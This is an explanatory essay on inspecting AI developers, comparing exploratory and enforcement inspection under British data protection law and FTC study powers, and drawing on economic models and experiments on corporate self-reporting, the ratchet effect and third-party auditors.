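# Inspection for learning and inspection for enforcement in AI oversight

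## Two purposes of inspection and the powers behind them

In a regulatory inspection, a public authority examines a firm's records, premises, products and staff. The purpose is broadly either to learn how something works or to find and punish breaches of the law. Data protection, financial and safety regulators inspect for both purposes. Governments now face the same choice over the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models. These companies know far more about their models than any official does, so what inspectors learn depends a good deal on what the companies choose to tell them. A company may tell them less if it fears a fine or if nobody can force it to answer.

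In a hypothetical case, a company has built a chatbot with a filter meant to stop it from giving out private individuals' home addresses. The company's website describes the filter as reliable. On a Thursday, an engineer finds that the filter fails in about one long conversation in ten and writes a memo to the head of safety. An inspector from the data protection authority is due the following Wednesday.

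Suppose she is coming to learn. She is visiting several companies to see how they test such filters, and this one agreed to the visit. She plans a thematic review, which studies one practice across several firms and usually names none of them. The engineer would like to show her the memo, since she may know whether other companies have found the same fault. The company's lawyer is less keen, because the inspector has colleagues who bring cases, and a rule about long conversations might follow within a year. If the company doesn't mention the fault, she may well leave without learning of it, because she has no reason to ask about conversation length.

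Suppose instead that a complaint prompted the visit, and the inspector wants to establish whether the company broke the law on personal data. The lawyer takes charge, and staff answer the inspector's questions but volunteer nothing. But she also brings a formal demand for every test of the filter, which covers the memo because it records a test. In Britain, hiding the memo from her after that demand would be a crime. She could therefore get the memo through goodwill on the friendly visit or through a well-drafted demand on the hostile one, though either could fail.

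### Five points of difference

An exploratory inspection is mainly meant to inform the regulator, whether the firm takes part by choice or by compulsion. An enforcement inspection is meant to establish whether the firm broke a rule, and can lead to a sanction. Other writers define their terms differently. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, defined regulatory inspection of algorithms in its evidence on the Online Safety Bill as a way to assess compliance with regulations and norms, which emphasizes enforcement. Van Loo (2019), in *The Missing Regulatory State*, writes of "regulatory monitoring", the collection of information that an agency can compel a business to provide without suspecting any particular wrongdoing. Such monitoring can serve either purpose. Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy*, want agencies to be able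 to use it both to check compliance with existing law and to understand digital systems well enough to write better law.

Inspection powers vary on five separate points: whether the firm may refuse, who chooses the questions, what the regulator may do with the findings, who sees the findings, and the consequences of a false answer. Because of this variation, actual powers do not always fit a simple division between voluntary, gentle inspection for exploration and compulsory, harsh inspection for enforcement.

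The Data Protection Act 2018 gives Britain's Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, powers of both kinds. Part 5 (*The Information Commissioner*) provides for a consensual audit, which a firm can refuse and which tests whether it follows good practice. Part 6 (*Enforcement*) contains the compulsory powers. An information notice allows the Commissioner to demand answers or documents. An assessment notice allows the Commissioner's staff to enter premises, watch the firm at work and check whether it has complied with the law.

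The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can compel companies to answer questions for exploratory studies. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children. It acted under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which it describes as authority for wide-ranging studies without "a specific law enforcement purpose". Its *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to respond and required a company official to swear to the answers.

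| | Consensual audit (Britain) | Section 6(b) study (United States) | Information notice on a suspected breach (Britain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the firm refuse? | Yes | No | No, though it may appeal |
| Who chooses the questions? | The regulator, within what the firm accepts | The regulator | The regulator |
| What may the regulator do with the findings? | Must give the firm the results; the section sets no limit on other uses | Conduct a study | Order changes, ban the processing of data, or fine |
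| Who sees them? | The firm and the regulator; the section has no rule on publication | The public, with confidential data only in aggregate or anonymous form | The regulator, and a court if the dispute reaches one |
| What does a false answer cost? | The section creates no offence | The company's official has sworn to it | A criminal offence, if knowing or reckless |

The middle column matters most for AI developers, and its third row is the least comfortable for them. The statement that a study has no specific enforcement purpose describes the study's aim and does not promise anything about how the information will be used later. The FTC's questions in 2025 included how the companies complied with the federal rule on children's online privacy. Its order also let a company point to answers it had already given under a civil investigative demand, the FTC's tool for investigations, so material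 can move at least from an investigation into a study. On 30 September 2026, CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported an actual investigation, which an FTC spokesperson confirmed, according to Telecompaper's *FTC confirms investigation into AI companies over safety concerns*. OpenAI was therefore subject to both a study and an investigation by the FTC within about thirteen months. Studies do have their own natural end, however. The FTC (2025) closed an earlier one, on partnerships between large cloud companies and AI developers, by publishing a staff report.

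Agencies also differ in how closely inspectors work with enforcement lawyers. Van Loo writes that bank examiners in the United States usually decide on their own how a bank should correct a violation, and can refer the matter to enforcement lawyers if the bank resists. At the Environmental Protection Agency, inspectors and lawyers work together on all but minor violations. The FTC does little routine monitoring, and was one of only four among nineteen large federal regulators that relied more on lawyers than on monitoring staff. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills recommends supervision for AI, in which supervisors have both continuing access to non-public information and discretion over how to respond.

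### Compulsion without punishment

The power to compel answers is separate from the power to punish. A regulator can force a firm to answer while promising not to punish it for what it says, or it can ask politely, receive a frank reply and impose a fine because of it. The company with the faulty filter may therefore be at greater risk in a voluntary conversation without such a promise than in a compelled one with it.

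Such a promise is a use restriction, which is a rule or undertaking that information given for one purpose will not be used to punish whoever gave it. Its value depends on its wording. Under the British Act, a statement made in reply to an information notice cannot be used as evidence against the person who made it in a prosecution under the Act, unless the charge is lying in the reply or the person later gives evidence that contradicts it. The restriction covers prosecutions but does not mention the fines that the Commissioner can impose without one, and for most companies a fine is the likelier threat. It also protects the statement but probably not a document that already existed, so the engineer's explanation would have some protection and the memo little or none. Cohen and colleagues propose a different restriction, which would keep what agencies collect out of unrelated criminal, immigration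 and national security investigations. That would reassure a company's users more than the company, which is worried about the related investigation.

Restrictions on punishment don't stop a regulator from learning. If the memo leads to a stricter rule on filters two years later, nobody has punished the company, but it is still worse off for having been frank. Economists use the term "ratchet effect" for the incentive this gives firms to hide what they know.

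Legal privilege puts certain communications between a client and a lawyer entirely beyond the regulator's reach. In the British Act, it covers advice on data protection law and communications with third parties made for the purposes of legal proceedings. It does not cover an engineer's memo to the head of safety, but it might cover a test that the company's lawyers commissioned because they expected a lawsuit. A company that fears enforcement therefore has a reason to run its most awkward tests through its lawyers.

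The protection against self-incrimination is the right not to supply evidence of one's own crime. The British version has a large exception for offences under the Data Protection Act itself. A person may withhold an answer that would expose them to prosecution for another crime, but must generally give one that reveals an offence under the Act, in which case the use restriction protects them instead of the right to silence. The same rules apply to a newer power. Since 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has allowed a Commissioner who suspects a breach to summon a company's present or former staff and require them to answer questions. An assessment notice, by contrast, secures interviews only with willing staff.

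### Candour and how to observe it

Candour means volunteering unfavourable facts, answering completely and answering truthfully. A company can do some of these without the others. The company could answer every question on Wednesday fully and honestly without ever mentioning long conversations. It could also volunteer a small fault to draw attention away from a large one.

Truthfulness is the easiest to check, at least where the regulator can repeat the test or compare the answer with logs. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants inspectors of social media platforms to have evidence of policies, the processes staff follow and outcomes, and a false account is hard to keep consistent across all three. To judge completeness, someone has to know what information the firm held. The FTC's order partly addresses this by requiring a company that cannot answer in full to explain what is missing and why,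 and to name whoever holds any information it lacks. Otherwise, gaps tend to emerge later, when a lawsuit or a former employee reveals a document the firm left out.

Voluntary disclosure is the hardest part to measure, because nobody has a list of the facts that firms kept to themselves. A regulator can count unprompted disclosures, but the count may rise because firms are franker or because they have more faults. A better measure is the share of all faults that eventually came to light, by any route, that the firm knew about and had reported, but a regulator can calculate this only years later.

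Depending on how a question is worded, a firm may have to disclose facts that would otherwise come out only if the firm volunteered them. The FTC asked each company to list every safeguard it had considered or tested before release, say whether it adopted each one, and explain why it rejected the rest. A company that leaves out a rejected safeguard has therefore given an incomplete response to an order that an official answered under oath.

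None of this helps when the firm itself does not know how its system behaves. Cohen and colleagues observe that companies sometimes choose not to study their own systems, and propose letting agencies order a company to run an experiment and hand over the result. Without such a power, a company that never tested its system in long conversations would fully satisfy all three parts of candour.

### The timing problem

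An inspector cannot ask a precise question about a fault she has never heard of. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in general terms in 1980. As Genus and Stirling recount in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he argued that people can control a technology early on but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and that by the time the harms are apparent, control has become expensive and slow. It is slow partly because businesses and users by then have a stake in leaving the technology alone. Early rules add to the delay, because firms build their products and compliance departments around them. With generative AI, many risks became apparent only after wide deployment, according to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026).

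The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, counts civil aviation and nuclear power as successes. Nobody could calculate the chance of rare accidents well, but competent organisations ran the systems, at few sites or with standard designs, and regulators could watch them. The article lists AI among the harder cases, technologies so loosely defined that both knowledge and control are weak. That seems right for the many uses of AI, but less so for the companies that build the most capable models, because they are few and easy to find.

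Collingridge advised keeping options open and preferring decisions that people can later correct. Exploratory inspection fits that advice because it gives the regulator knowledge before it sets a rule. It also happens when the regulator depends most on companies to volunteer information. By the time the inspector knows to ask about long conversations, the company may have millions of users relying on the filter and much more to lose by answering.

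### Developers, deployers and the evidence

A developer builds an AI model or system, and a deployer uses one in its own business. Many AI inspections examine deployers, such as a bank that screens loan applications with software it bought. The bank can show an inspector what data it feeds in and who reviews the results, but often it cannot explain how the supplier trained the model or which faults the supplier's tests found. The FTC allows for this in its order by asking whether the company or a third party developed the model behind each chatbot, and by putting questions about the model's training data only to companies that built their own.

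Lessons from deployers therefore apply only in part to developers. A developer that admits a fault usually has no one else to blame, whereas a deployer can often blame its supplier. Leaving firms' names out of a report also gives little anonymity to one of seven chatbot companies, though it hides one recruiter among hundreds.

The evidence on which kind of inspection draws more candour includes formal models, experiments and statistical studies, and little of it concerns AI developers directly. Formal models derive what a self-interested firm would disclose under given penalties and promises. They can expose arguments that only sound right, but they cannot show whether real firms behave as the model assumes. Experiments can isolate the effect of a promise or a threat by assigning it at random, but students playing for small stakes are a poor substitute for a company's general counsel. Statistical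 studies follow large numbers of real firms. However, firms that self-report, meaning they tell the regulator about a breach before it finds out, probably differed from the rest to begin with, and the data omit breaches that stayed hidden.

Case histories from aviation, banking and data protection show how a promise of protection holds up over decades and what breaks it, but the best-known cases are famous because they went unusually well or badly. Histories of how a finding became a rule can trace the finding into the rulebook, but they seldom show that the rule would not have been adopted without it. The record of AI developers' dealings with governments covers the relevant firms, but it is only a few years old, and the companies and agencies involved wrote much of it.

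## What formal models predict about disclosure

Suppose that the faulty address filter breaks data protection law and that only the company's own staff know about it. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models when an offender like this would tell the regulator. An offender that stays silent pays a sanction *s* if the regulator examines it, which happens with probability *p*, so silence costs *ps* on average. An offender that reports pays a penalty *r* for certain, and the regulator does not examine it. It therefore reports if *r* is no more than *ps*. If the regulator examines one company in five and the fine is £10 million, the company will report itself if the penalty for reporting is £2 million or less.

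Kaplow and Shavell were mainly interested in what confessions save the regulator. Suppose 30 of 100 companies have broken a rule. A regulator that examines one in five has to carry out 20 examinations. If it offers a penalty of £2 million for a confession, the 30 come forward, and it need only examine 14 of the other 70. Companies have no more reason to break the rule than before, because a breach still costs £2 million on average. Those that dislike risk are better off, since they face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

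A lower penalty would draw the same confessions but weaken deterrence. With no penalty, a company could break the rule, confess and keep the profit. Evidence from American state pollution laws offers some support for this. Guerrero and Innes found that limited immunity for firms that audit themselves tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity raised it.

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, when breaches differ in seriousness, the cheapest scheme is to most often inspect firms that report nothing and never inspect those that admit the worst breaches. The regulator in the model already knows what counts as a breach, and it wants confessions because they save inspections. A regulator that is still learning has good reason to inspect after a confession. For example, an inspector who wanted to understand filters would go first to the company that had just reported a bad one.

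Some offenders don't confess, although the model predicts that all of them will. Kaplow and Shavell suggested that the discount for confessing is often too small, that some offenders underestimate the risk or do not realise what they have done, and that others know their own chance of detection is unusually low. The last reason fits the address filter well. The engineer knows that the fault appears only in long conversations, so if the regulator's tests are short, the real chance of detection is far below one in five.

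Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, added repairable damage to the model. Firms that report also clean up, whereas silent firms do so only if the authority catches them. Early reporting therefore limits harm as well as saving examinations, since a faulty chatbot filter, for example, gives out more addresses every week. The argument suits oil spills better than software, because a beach clean-up is hard to hide, while a chatbot company can often repair a filter overnight and tell nobody. The repair protects its users, but the regulator and any rival with the same fault learn nothing from it.

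### Firms that would rather not know

Both models assume that the firm knows about its breach. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) dropped that assumption in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, with a real case in mind. The Coors Brewing Company carried out a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal ethanol emissions, and disclosed the result. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known of the emissions without the review.

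One paper models a firm that first decides whether to look for faults and then whether to fix what it finds. Looking creates documents and potential whistleblowers, so it raises the chance that the regulator will discover anything the firm leaves unfixed. In one of the paper's examples, the regulator catches 30% of firms that have looked and 15% of those that have not. Suppose the fault does £10 million of harm and costs £7 million to fix. For a firm that has looked to expect a penalty equal to the harm, the regulator must set the fine at about £33 million. A firm that has not looked then expects to pay only £5 million, which is less than the cost of the repair. It would therefore lose money by finding and fixing the fault, even if the search were free, although the repair would prevent £3 million more harm than it cost.

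If the fine were doubled for everyone, a firm that had not looked would expect to pay the right amount, but one that had looked would expect to pay £20 million for £10 million of harm. Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed charging about £33 million to firms that looked and £67 million to those that did not. Since a regulator can seldom observe how hard a firm has looked, they also proposed several substitutes.

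One of these proposals sets the fine according to how the regulator discovered the fault. If the regulator found it through the firm's own documents, the firm probably looked, so the fine should be lower. In their example, 70% of the caught firms that had looked are caught through a revealing document, compared with 20% of those that had not. Fines of one and a third times the harm with a document, and eight times the harm without one, make the average cost equal to the harm in both cases. (The article's text gives the first figure as one-third, but its equations require one and a third.) The engineer's memo would reduce the company's fine under this scheme, whereas in ordinary enforcement it would probably increase the fine by proving that the company knew. Another proposal adds a penalty for faults that the firm would have fixed had it looked. This penalizes firms for their ignorance, although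 the criminal law usually punishes knowledge.

Pfaff and Sanchirico also considered lower fines for firms that disclose their violations, a discount the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered in some form since the 1980s. Its 1995 policy waived the punitive part of the fine if a firm found a violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it within ten days and corrected it within sixty, among other conditions. Such a discount encourages firms to look for violations, since a firm that has not looked has nothing to disclose. But this works only if disclosures are truthful. Pfaff and Sanchirico warned that a firm might report its milder faults to draw attention away from serious ones, or invent a moderate fault without having looked.

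### The ratchet effect

Even a regulator that waives a fine will find it hard to forget what it has learned. The formal theory of the ratchet effect began with central planning. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) models a planner who sets a factory's bonus without knowing how productive the factory is. If the factory produces a lot this year, the planner learns that it can and offers less generous terms next year. A productive factory therefore holds back to appear less productive. To get it to reveal its productivity, the planner has to pay a higher bonus this year than it would if there were no next year. In an earlier version, Freixas and colleagues (1983) showed that when the future matters a great deal to the factory, the necessary bonus can be so large that the planner does better to let the factory keep hiding its productivity.

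The problem arises because the planner cannot commit to future terms. If it could, it would never do worse and would often do better. Freixas and colleagues suggested that planners fail to commit because they remain free to change the terms, because a successor may not feel bound by them, and because a complete plan would have to allow for everything the planner might learn. A regulator faces the same difficulties. It can promise an AI developer that it won't impose a fine, and may keep its word, but it cannot promise that a later government or legislature will ignore what the developer revealed. Tirole and Laffont (1988) studied a similar two-period relationship in which the better-informed side may refuse the second set of terms and leave. A developer has that option in a voluntary testing programme, but under a statute it could leave only by giving up the market.

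A factory hides how much it can produce. A developer may want to hide both that a fault is serious and that the remedy is cheap. Hiding the low cost of a remedy is closer to what the factory does, and it may matter more for future rules, because a regulator that knows a safeguard is affordable can require it. The FTC's question about safeguards that companies had considered and rejected bears directly on whether such remedies were affordable.

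A small calculation shows how the ratchet effect changes the decision to report. It is a simplification for illustration and comes from none of these papers. The regulator catches a silent firm with probability *p*. The firm then pays the fine *F*, an extra penalty for concealment *K*, and the cost *T* of complying with new rules that follow from the discovery. A firm that reports pays the reduced penalty *r* and the cost *T* for certain. It reports if

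*r* + *T* ≤ *p*(*F* + *K* + *T*).

In the table, the fine is £10 million and firms that report get full immunity, so *r* is zero. Amounts are in millions of pounds.

| Situation | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.2, no new rules | 0 | 2 | Report |
| *p* = 0.2, new rules cost 5 | 5 | 3 | Stay silent |
| *p* = 0.4, new rules cost 5 | 5 | 6 | Report |
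| *p* = 0.2, new rules cost 5, concealment penalty of 10 | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |

With a one-in-five chance of detection, immunity from fines persuades the company to report only if the new rules would cost it £2.5 million or less. If they would cost £5 million, the regulator would have to pay the company £2 million to report. A use restriction can reduce *r* to zero but cannot change *T*. Better detection and penalties for concealment still encourage reporting, but both are forms of enforcement. In this calculation, a regulator that wants a company to report a fault with costly implications needs some way to find the fault without the company's report.

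The calculation assumes that new rules follow only if the firm reports or the regulator catches it. In practice, they might also follow if another firm reports the same fault or a newspaper finds it. If the firm in the second row thinks there is at least a 60% chance of new rules even if it stays silent, it should report, because silence would do little to prevent them.

### Repeated visits and escalating sanctions

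Inspectors and firms usually meet more than once. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, modelled their dealings as a repeated game. On each visit the firm can comply or evade, and the agency can be flexible or strict. If they met only once, each would have a reason to take advantage of the other. The firm could hide its faults from a flexible inspector, and the inspector could punish faults that the firm had admitted. If both did so, the result would be strict inspection of an evasive firm, which is worse for both than cooperation.

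Cooperation can last if the regulator punishes evasion but returns to leniency once the company complies again, and if the company cares enough about later visits to give up a quick gain. Suppose that hiding a fault saves a company £3 million now, but strict treatment costs it an extra £1 million a year once the regulator finds out. If the regulator is sure to find out soon, a company that expects to deal with the same regulator for ten years does better financially by disclosing the fault, while one that expects a buyer or a new government to end the relationship within two years does better by hiding it.

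In 1992 the American legal scholar Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite used similar reasoning to design a practical scheme they called responsive regulation. The regulator starts with persuasion. If the firm resists, the regulator moves up to warnings, then civil and criminal penalties, and finally suspension or revocation of the firm's licence. Ayres and Braithwaite drew these steps as a pyramid because they expected most cases to end at the bottom. The severe sanctions at the top give firms a reason to respond to persuasion, and the steps in between make the threat believable. A regulator that can only send a letter or close the business has little influence over a company with a minor fault, because the company knows the regulator will not close it.

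Responsive regulation promises a mild response to a company that admits a fault early. But the regulator can escalate only against conduct it can see, so a company that hides a fault in its filter and is polite to the inspector looks cooperative and stays at the bottom of the enforcement pyramid. Mild treatment also doesn't remove the ratchet effect, because a disclosure may still lead to a stricter rule for the whole industry.

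### How a regulator breaks an industry's silence

*Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) directly addresses information for rule-making. It starts from the premise that firms in an industry have to maintain silence together. When one firm explains a hazard or a cheap remedy, the regulator learns about the whole industry, and nobody can take the information back. The paper models this problem as a game between two firms. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the value of the outcome to Firm A and then to Firm B.

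| | Both stay silent | Only A reveals | Only B reveals | Both reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with the same interests | 10, 10 | 8, 0 | 0, 8 | 6, 6 |
| Firm B can gain from a new rule | 10, 10 | 8, 0 | 0, 11 | 4, 6 |

In the first game, both firms do best by keeping quiet, and they will if they trust each other. In the second, Firm B does better by talking whatever Firm A does, perhaps because a new rule would cost its rival more. Firm A expects this and talks too, which leaves both worse off than if they had kept quiet. Suspicion alone can have the same effect, since Firm A should talk first if it wrongly believes that Firm B is about to talk. A regulator can also change the game by offering a firm a favour for talking. If Firm B would get only 9 from being the only one to talk, a favour worth 2 would be enough to persuade it, much as prosecutors offer deals to minor members of a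 conspiracy.

One real example comes from the 1970s, when makers of aerosol products tried to stay united against a ban on chlorofluorocarbon propellants, which damage the ozone layer. The S.C. Johnson Wax Company then announced that it would stop using them, which showed officials that a ban was feasible. It had developed water-based propellants twenty years earlier and used chlorofluorocarbons in only a small fraction of its aerosols, so the ban cost it less than its competitors and may even have helped it. Information of this kind can be accurate but one-sided, because a regulator that relies on the firm with the least to lose will hear a lot about problems that firm has already solved.

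Firms that share information with regulators risk punishment by the rest of the industry. A former executive of a large retailer told Coglianese and colleagues that after his company cooperated with regulators, other firms bad-mouthed it and sometimes tried to hold up its new construction projects. Coglianese and colleagues therefore advise regulators to look first for firms or employees with a reason to talk, approach them quietly and protect their identities. They suggest that compulsory demands should usually come later, unless the matter is urgent or the regulator wants to confirm something it already knows. They acknowledge that this approach requires some secrecy in rule-making, which makes it harder for the public to see whether the regulator has become too close to its sources.

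They don't rely on compulsion, partly because officials struggle to tell whether an answer is complete. The Toxic Substances Control Act requires American companies to give the EPA their scientific studies of toxic chemicals. When the agency waived penalties for studies that companies had failed to hand over, it received 11,000 of them. Some companies blamed unclear rules, but the figure still shows how much can be missing when nobody can easily check whether companies have met a legal duty. The episode also shows that an amnesty can work when the documents are old, perhaps because old studies are less likely to lead to costly new rules.

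A regulator with no legal power to inspect can sometimes get in because it is preparing a rule. The US Food and Drug Administration had no authority to inspect cigarette factories, and nobody on the team preparing its tobacco rule had been inside one until the chief executive of Philip Morris agreed to show them round. Coglianese and colleagues suspect that the company hoped to prevent or soften the rule. Such help can be worthwhile. In the earlier calculation, if the company's help reduced the cost of the new rules from £5 million to £3 million, reporting would cost it no more than silence, even without a penalty for concealment.

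Some of their other tactics are harder to use in a long relationship. They note that a regulator may want to play down the importance of its requests, and that few of the tobacco farmers who talked to investigators can have understood how the agency would use their answers. Such tactics may work once, but in Scholz's repeated game, a firm that felt tricked would have good reason to bring a lawyer to the next meeting.

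### Where AI developers fit the assumptions

The classic models of self-reporting assume many small firms. In *Self-reporting and Market Structure*, Rablen and Samuel (2021) modeled markets dominated by a few large firms. In these markets, self-reporting still benefits society overall because it makes enforcement cheaper, but it can reduce compliance. If an audit costs the same for a large firm as for a small one, a regulator that introduces self-reporting in a concentrated market will audit less often, and firms will then do less to prevent harm. If the cost of an audit rises with the size of the firm, the result reverses. AI could fit either case, because testing a model costs about the same however many people use it, but checking its behavior in different products costs more as the number of products grows.

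Having few firms also changes what each one gains from silence. One recruiter among hundreds can assume that another will reveal a common fault, so its own silence is unlikely to prevent a new rule, whereas one of five leading developers may think that its silence will prevent one. A small group can also keep an agreement to stay quiet more easily, since each member can see who broke it. But a regulator can get to know five companies well, and all of them can expect to deal with it for years, which favours cooperation in Scholz's model. Fast-changing products and unsettled laws make cooperation less likely, because a company may doubt that today's regulator will still be in charge when its candour should bring a benefit.

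Pfaff and Sanchirico's model describes an AI developer's ignorance better than Kaplow and Shavell's does, but it also oversimplifies. In the model, a firm that looks for problems learns exactly what is wrong, but a developer that tests its filter on a thousand conversations learns only how the filter behaved in those conversations. There is no clear point at which the developer has looked, so a regulator could not fairly reward it for looking or punish it for failing to. The developer still has an incentive to avoid looking, because a test that nobody runs leaves no written record and the company can always say that it had other tests to run first.

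A developer's rivals may be the regulator's best source of information. Anyone with an account can question a competitor's chatbot and show the results to an official, which raises the chance of detection without any inspection. Developers may choose not to report a rival, though, because their own products share the fault or because they expect retaliation. Outside testing reveals little about unreleased models or rejected safeguards, which only insiders know about. To learn about these, the regulator depends on employees as well as companies, and Angelucci and Han note in their study of corporate crime that schemes to reward employees for reporting are rare.

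The greatest difficulty is that many AI faults may not break any rule yet, in which case the fine in the earlier calculation is zero. If new rules would cost the company £5 million and the chance of detection is one in five, reporting costs £5 million and silence costs £1 million on average. A promise of immunity is worth nothing to the company, because it has committed no offence. Only a concealment penalty of at least £20 million would make it report, and a regulator can impose one only if the law already requires companies to disclose such faults. A legislature can create that duty before anyone knows what the rules on the faults themselves should be. Without that duty, the regulator has to rely on companies that expect to gain from a rule, or that expect one anyway and want to help write it.

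## Experiments on self-reporting, auditors and inspections

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a firm confesses whenever the penalty for confessing is no higher than the penalty it would face on average if it stayed silent. Experimenters have tested this idea on students. They have also studied real factories, importers and workplaces by making some of a regulator's choices at random. Random choice matters because inspectors normally go where they expect trouble, so the firms they visit already differ from the rest. None of the experiments below involved AI developers.

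### Lower penalties for disclosure

In *An Investigation of Voluntary Discovery and Disclosure of Environmental Violations*, Murphy and Stranlund (2005) gave 180 students at the University of Massachusetts a production task. Each student chose the probability of an accident, from 5% to 95%, and earned more by taking less care. The computer then had a 60% chance of auditing each student and charged $2.50 for any accident it found, so an accident cost $1.50 on average.

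Each student also played six versions of the task with an option to disclose accidents for a smaller but certain penalty. In three of them, students learned for free whether they had had an accident. In the other three, they had to pay 20 cents to find out, and could not disclose without paying. The last two columns of the table give expected totals for all 180 students.

| Penalty for disclosing | Cost of finding out | Students who chose to disclose | Accidents | Audits needed |
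|---|---|---|---|---|
| No option to disclose | None | – | 92 | 108 |
| $2.35 | None | 38 | 83 | 96 |
| $1.50 | None | 79 | 91 | 82 |
| $0.97 | None | 117 | 112 | 61 |
| $1.50 | $0.20 | 66 | 86 | 86 |
| $0.97 | $0.20 | 94 | 99 | 73 |
| $0.60 | $0.20 | 134 | 119 | 51 |

The third row supports Kaplow and Shavell. With a penalty for disclosure equal to the average cost of silence, 79 students chose to disclose, accidents hardly changed, and the regulator needed about a quarter fewer audits. With a lower penalty of 97 cents, more students disclosed, but those who planned to disclose were more careless, choosing an average accident probability of 69%, compared with 50% for the others. Some of the extra disclosures therefore concerned accidents that would not have happened under a higher penalty.

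Many students did not behave as the model predicts. At the highest penalty, 38 of them chose to pay $2.35 for certain rather than $1.50 on average. At 97 cents, 63 stayed silent even though disclosure would have saved them 53 cents on average. Murphy and Stranlund suspected that attitudes to risk explained both groups' choices, but they did not measure those attitudes.

The 20-cent charge represents the cost of looking for faults. With a 97-cent penalty, the charge reduced the number of students willing to disclose from 117 to 94. Lowering the penalty to 60 cents more than offset the drop, but it also produced the most accidents of any version. A regulator that wants firms to search for faults has to offer a bigger discount on the penalty than one that only wants them to admit what they already know, and the bigger discount makes firms less careful.

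The students had to decide whether to disclose before they knew if an accident had happened. Disclosing then is probably easier than confessing afterwards, which is the choice the chatbot company faces once its engineer has written the memo.

### A direct question

In *Designing Self-Reporting Regimes to Encourage Truth Telling*, Friesen and Gangadharan (2012) let people decide whether to report an accident after it had happened. Their 115 participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of Queensland, played ten rounds without self-reporting and then twenty with it. An unreported accident carried a 50% chance of a fine of A$15, or A$7.50 on average, while a reported one cost A$12. The experimenters deliberately made reporting more expensive on average to see how much people would still report honestly.

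After an accident, the computer asked the 59 participants assigned to voluntary reporting whether they would like to report it. The other 56 had to file a report every round, so after an accident they had to either report it or falsely deny it. Both groups faced the same penalties, and a false report carried no extra fine.

Participants reported 10% of their accidents when reporting was voluntary and 20% when it was compulsory. The difference was uncertain in a simple comparison of the averages (p = 0.09) but statistically significant in regressions that controlled for risk aversion, age and other characteristics. Almost half of the participants never reported anything. Only five reported every accident, all of them in the compulsory group.

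Friesen and Gangadharan had also tested everyone's honesty beforehand. Participants solved number puzzles and paid themselves from an envelope of coins, believing nobody would check until they had left. A third took more than they had earned. These people later reported 5% of their accidents in the voluntary group and 18% in the compulsory group. Among the honest participants the figures were 13% and 21%, a gap that could be due to chance. The direct question therefore seems to have most affected people who would take money when nobody was looking. Friesen and Gangadharan attribute this to people finding an outright lie harder to excuse to themselves than silence. They also note that participants in the voluntary group may have seen silence as the default.

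The result suggests that broad questions work better for a regulator, such as whether the company knows of any circumstances in which its filter fails, because the company would have to lie to hide a failure it knows about. Companies usually reply through lawyers, who may feel less discomfort than a student does, but the FTC requires an official to swear to the answers, which puts that official in the student's position.

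Participants in the experiment hid 80% of their accidents when asked directly. Real demands for information should get more honest answers where a false reply is a crime. Being able to self-report may also make people more careless. Once participants could report accidents, they chose the most careless option, which made an accident certain, in 33% of decisions, compared with 23% before. But the reporting rounds always came second, so experience or boredom may explain the change.

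### Who picks and pays the auditor

A regulator can also get information from someone other than the firm. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, who measures their pollution in three seasons. The formal safeguards were strong: an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years running, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to practise. However, plants chose and paid their own auditors.

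In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost the auditor about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported. A plant could shop around for a favourable report and make payment depend on it, so auditors competed on leniency and price, and had no reason to spend money on measurements if the result was already agreed.

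Working with the state's pollution control board, the researchers randomly divided 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups. One group went on hiring auditors as before. For the other group, the researchers made four changes over two years:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random. The plant could no longer dismiss an auditor who brought bad news, and a reputation for leniency no longer won the auditor any work.
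2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year. This covered the cost of real measurements and did not depend on the findings.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Without these checks, an auditor could have pocketed the higher fee or taken a bribe from the plant.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched those of the colleges. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

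Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked plants that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported 7% of airborne particle readings as above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where a false reading would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The four changes reduced that share by about 80%.

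Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant it was randomly assigned than at one that had hired it. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The researchers introduced the four changes together, so they could not separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

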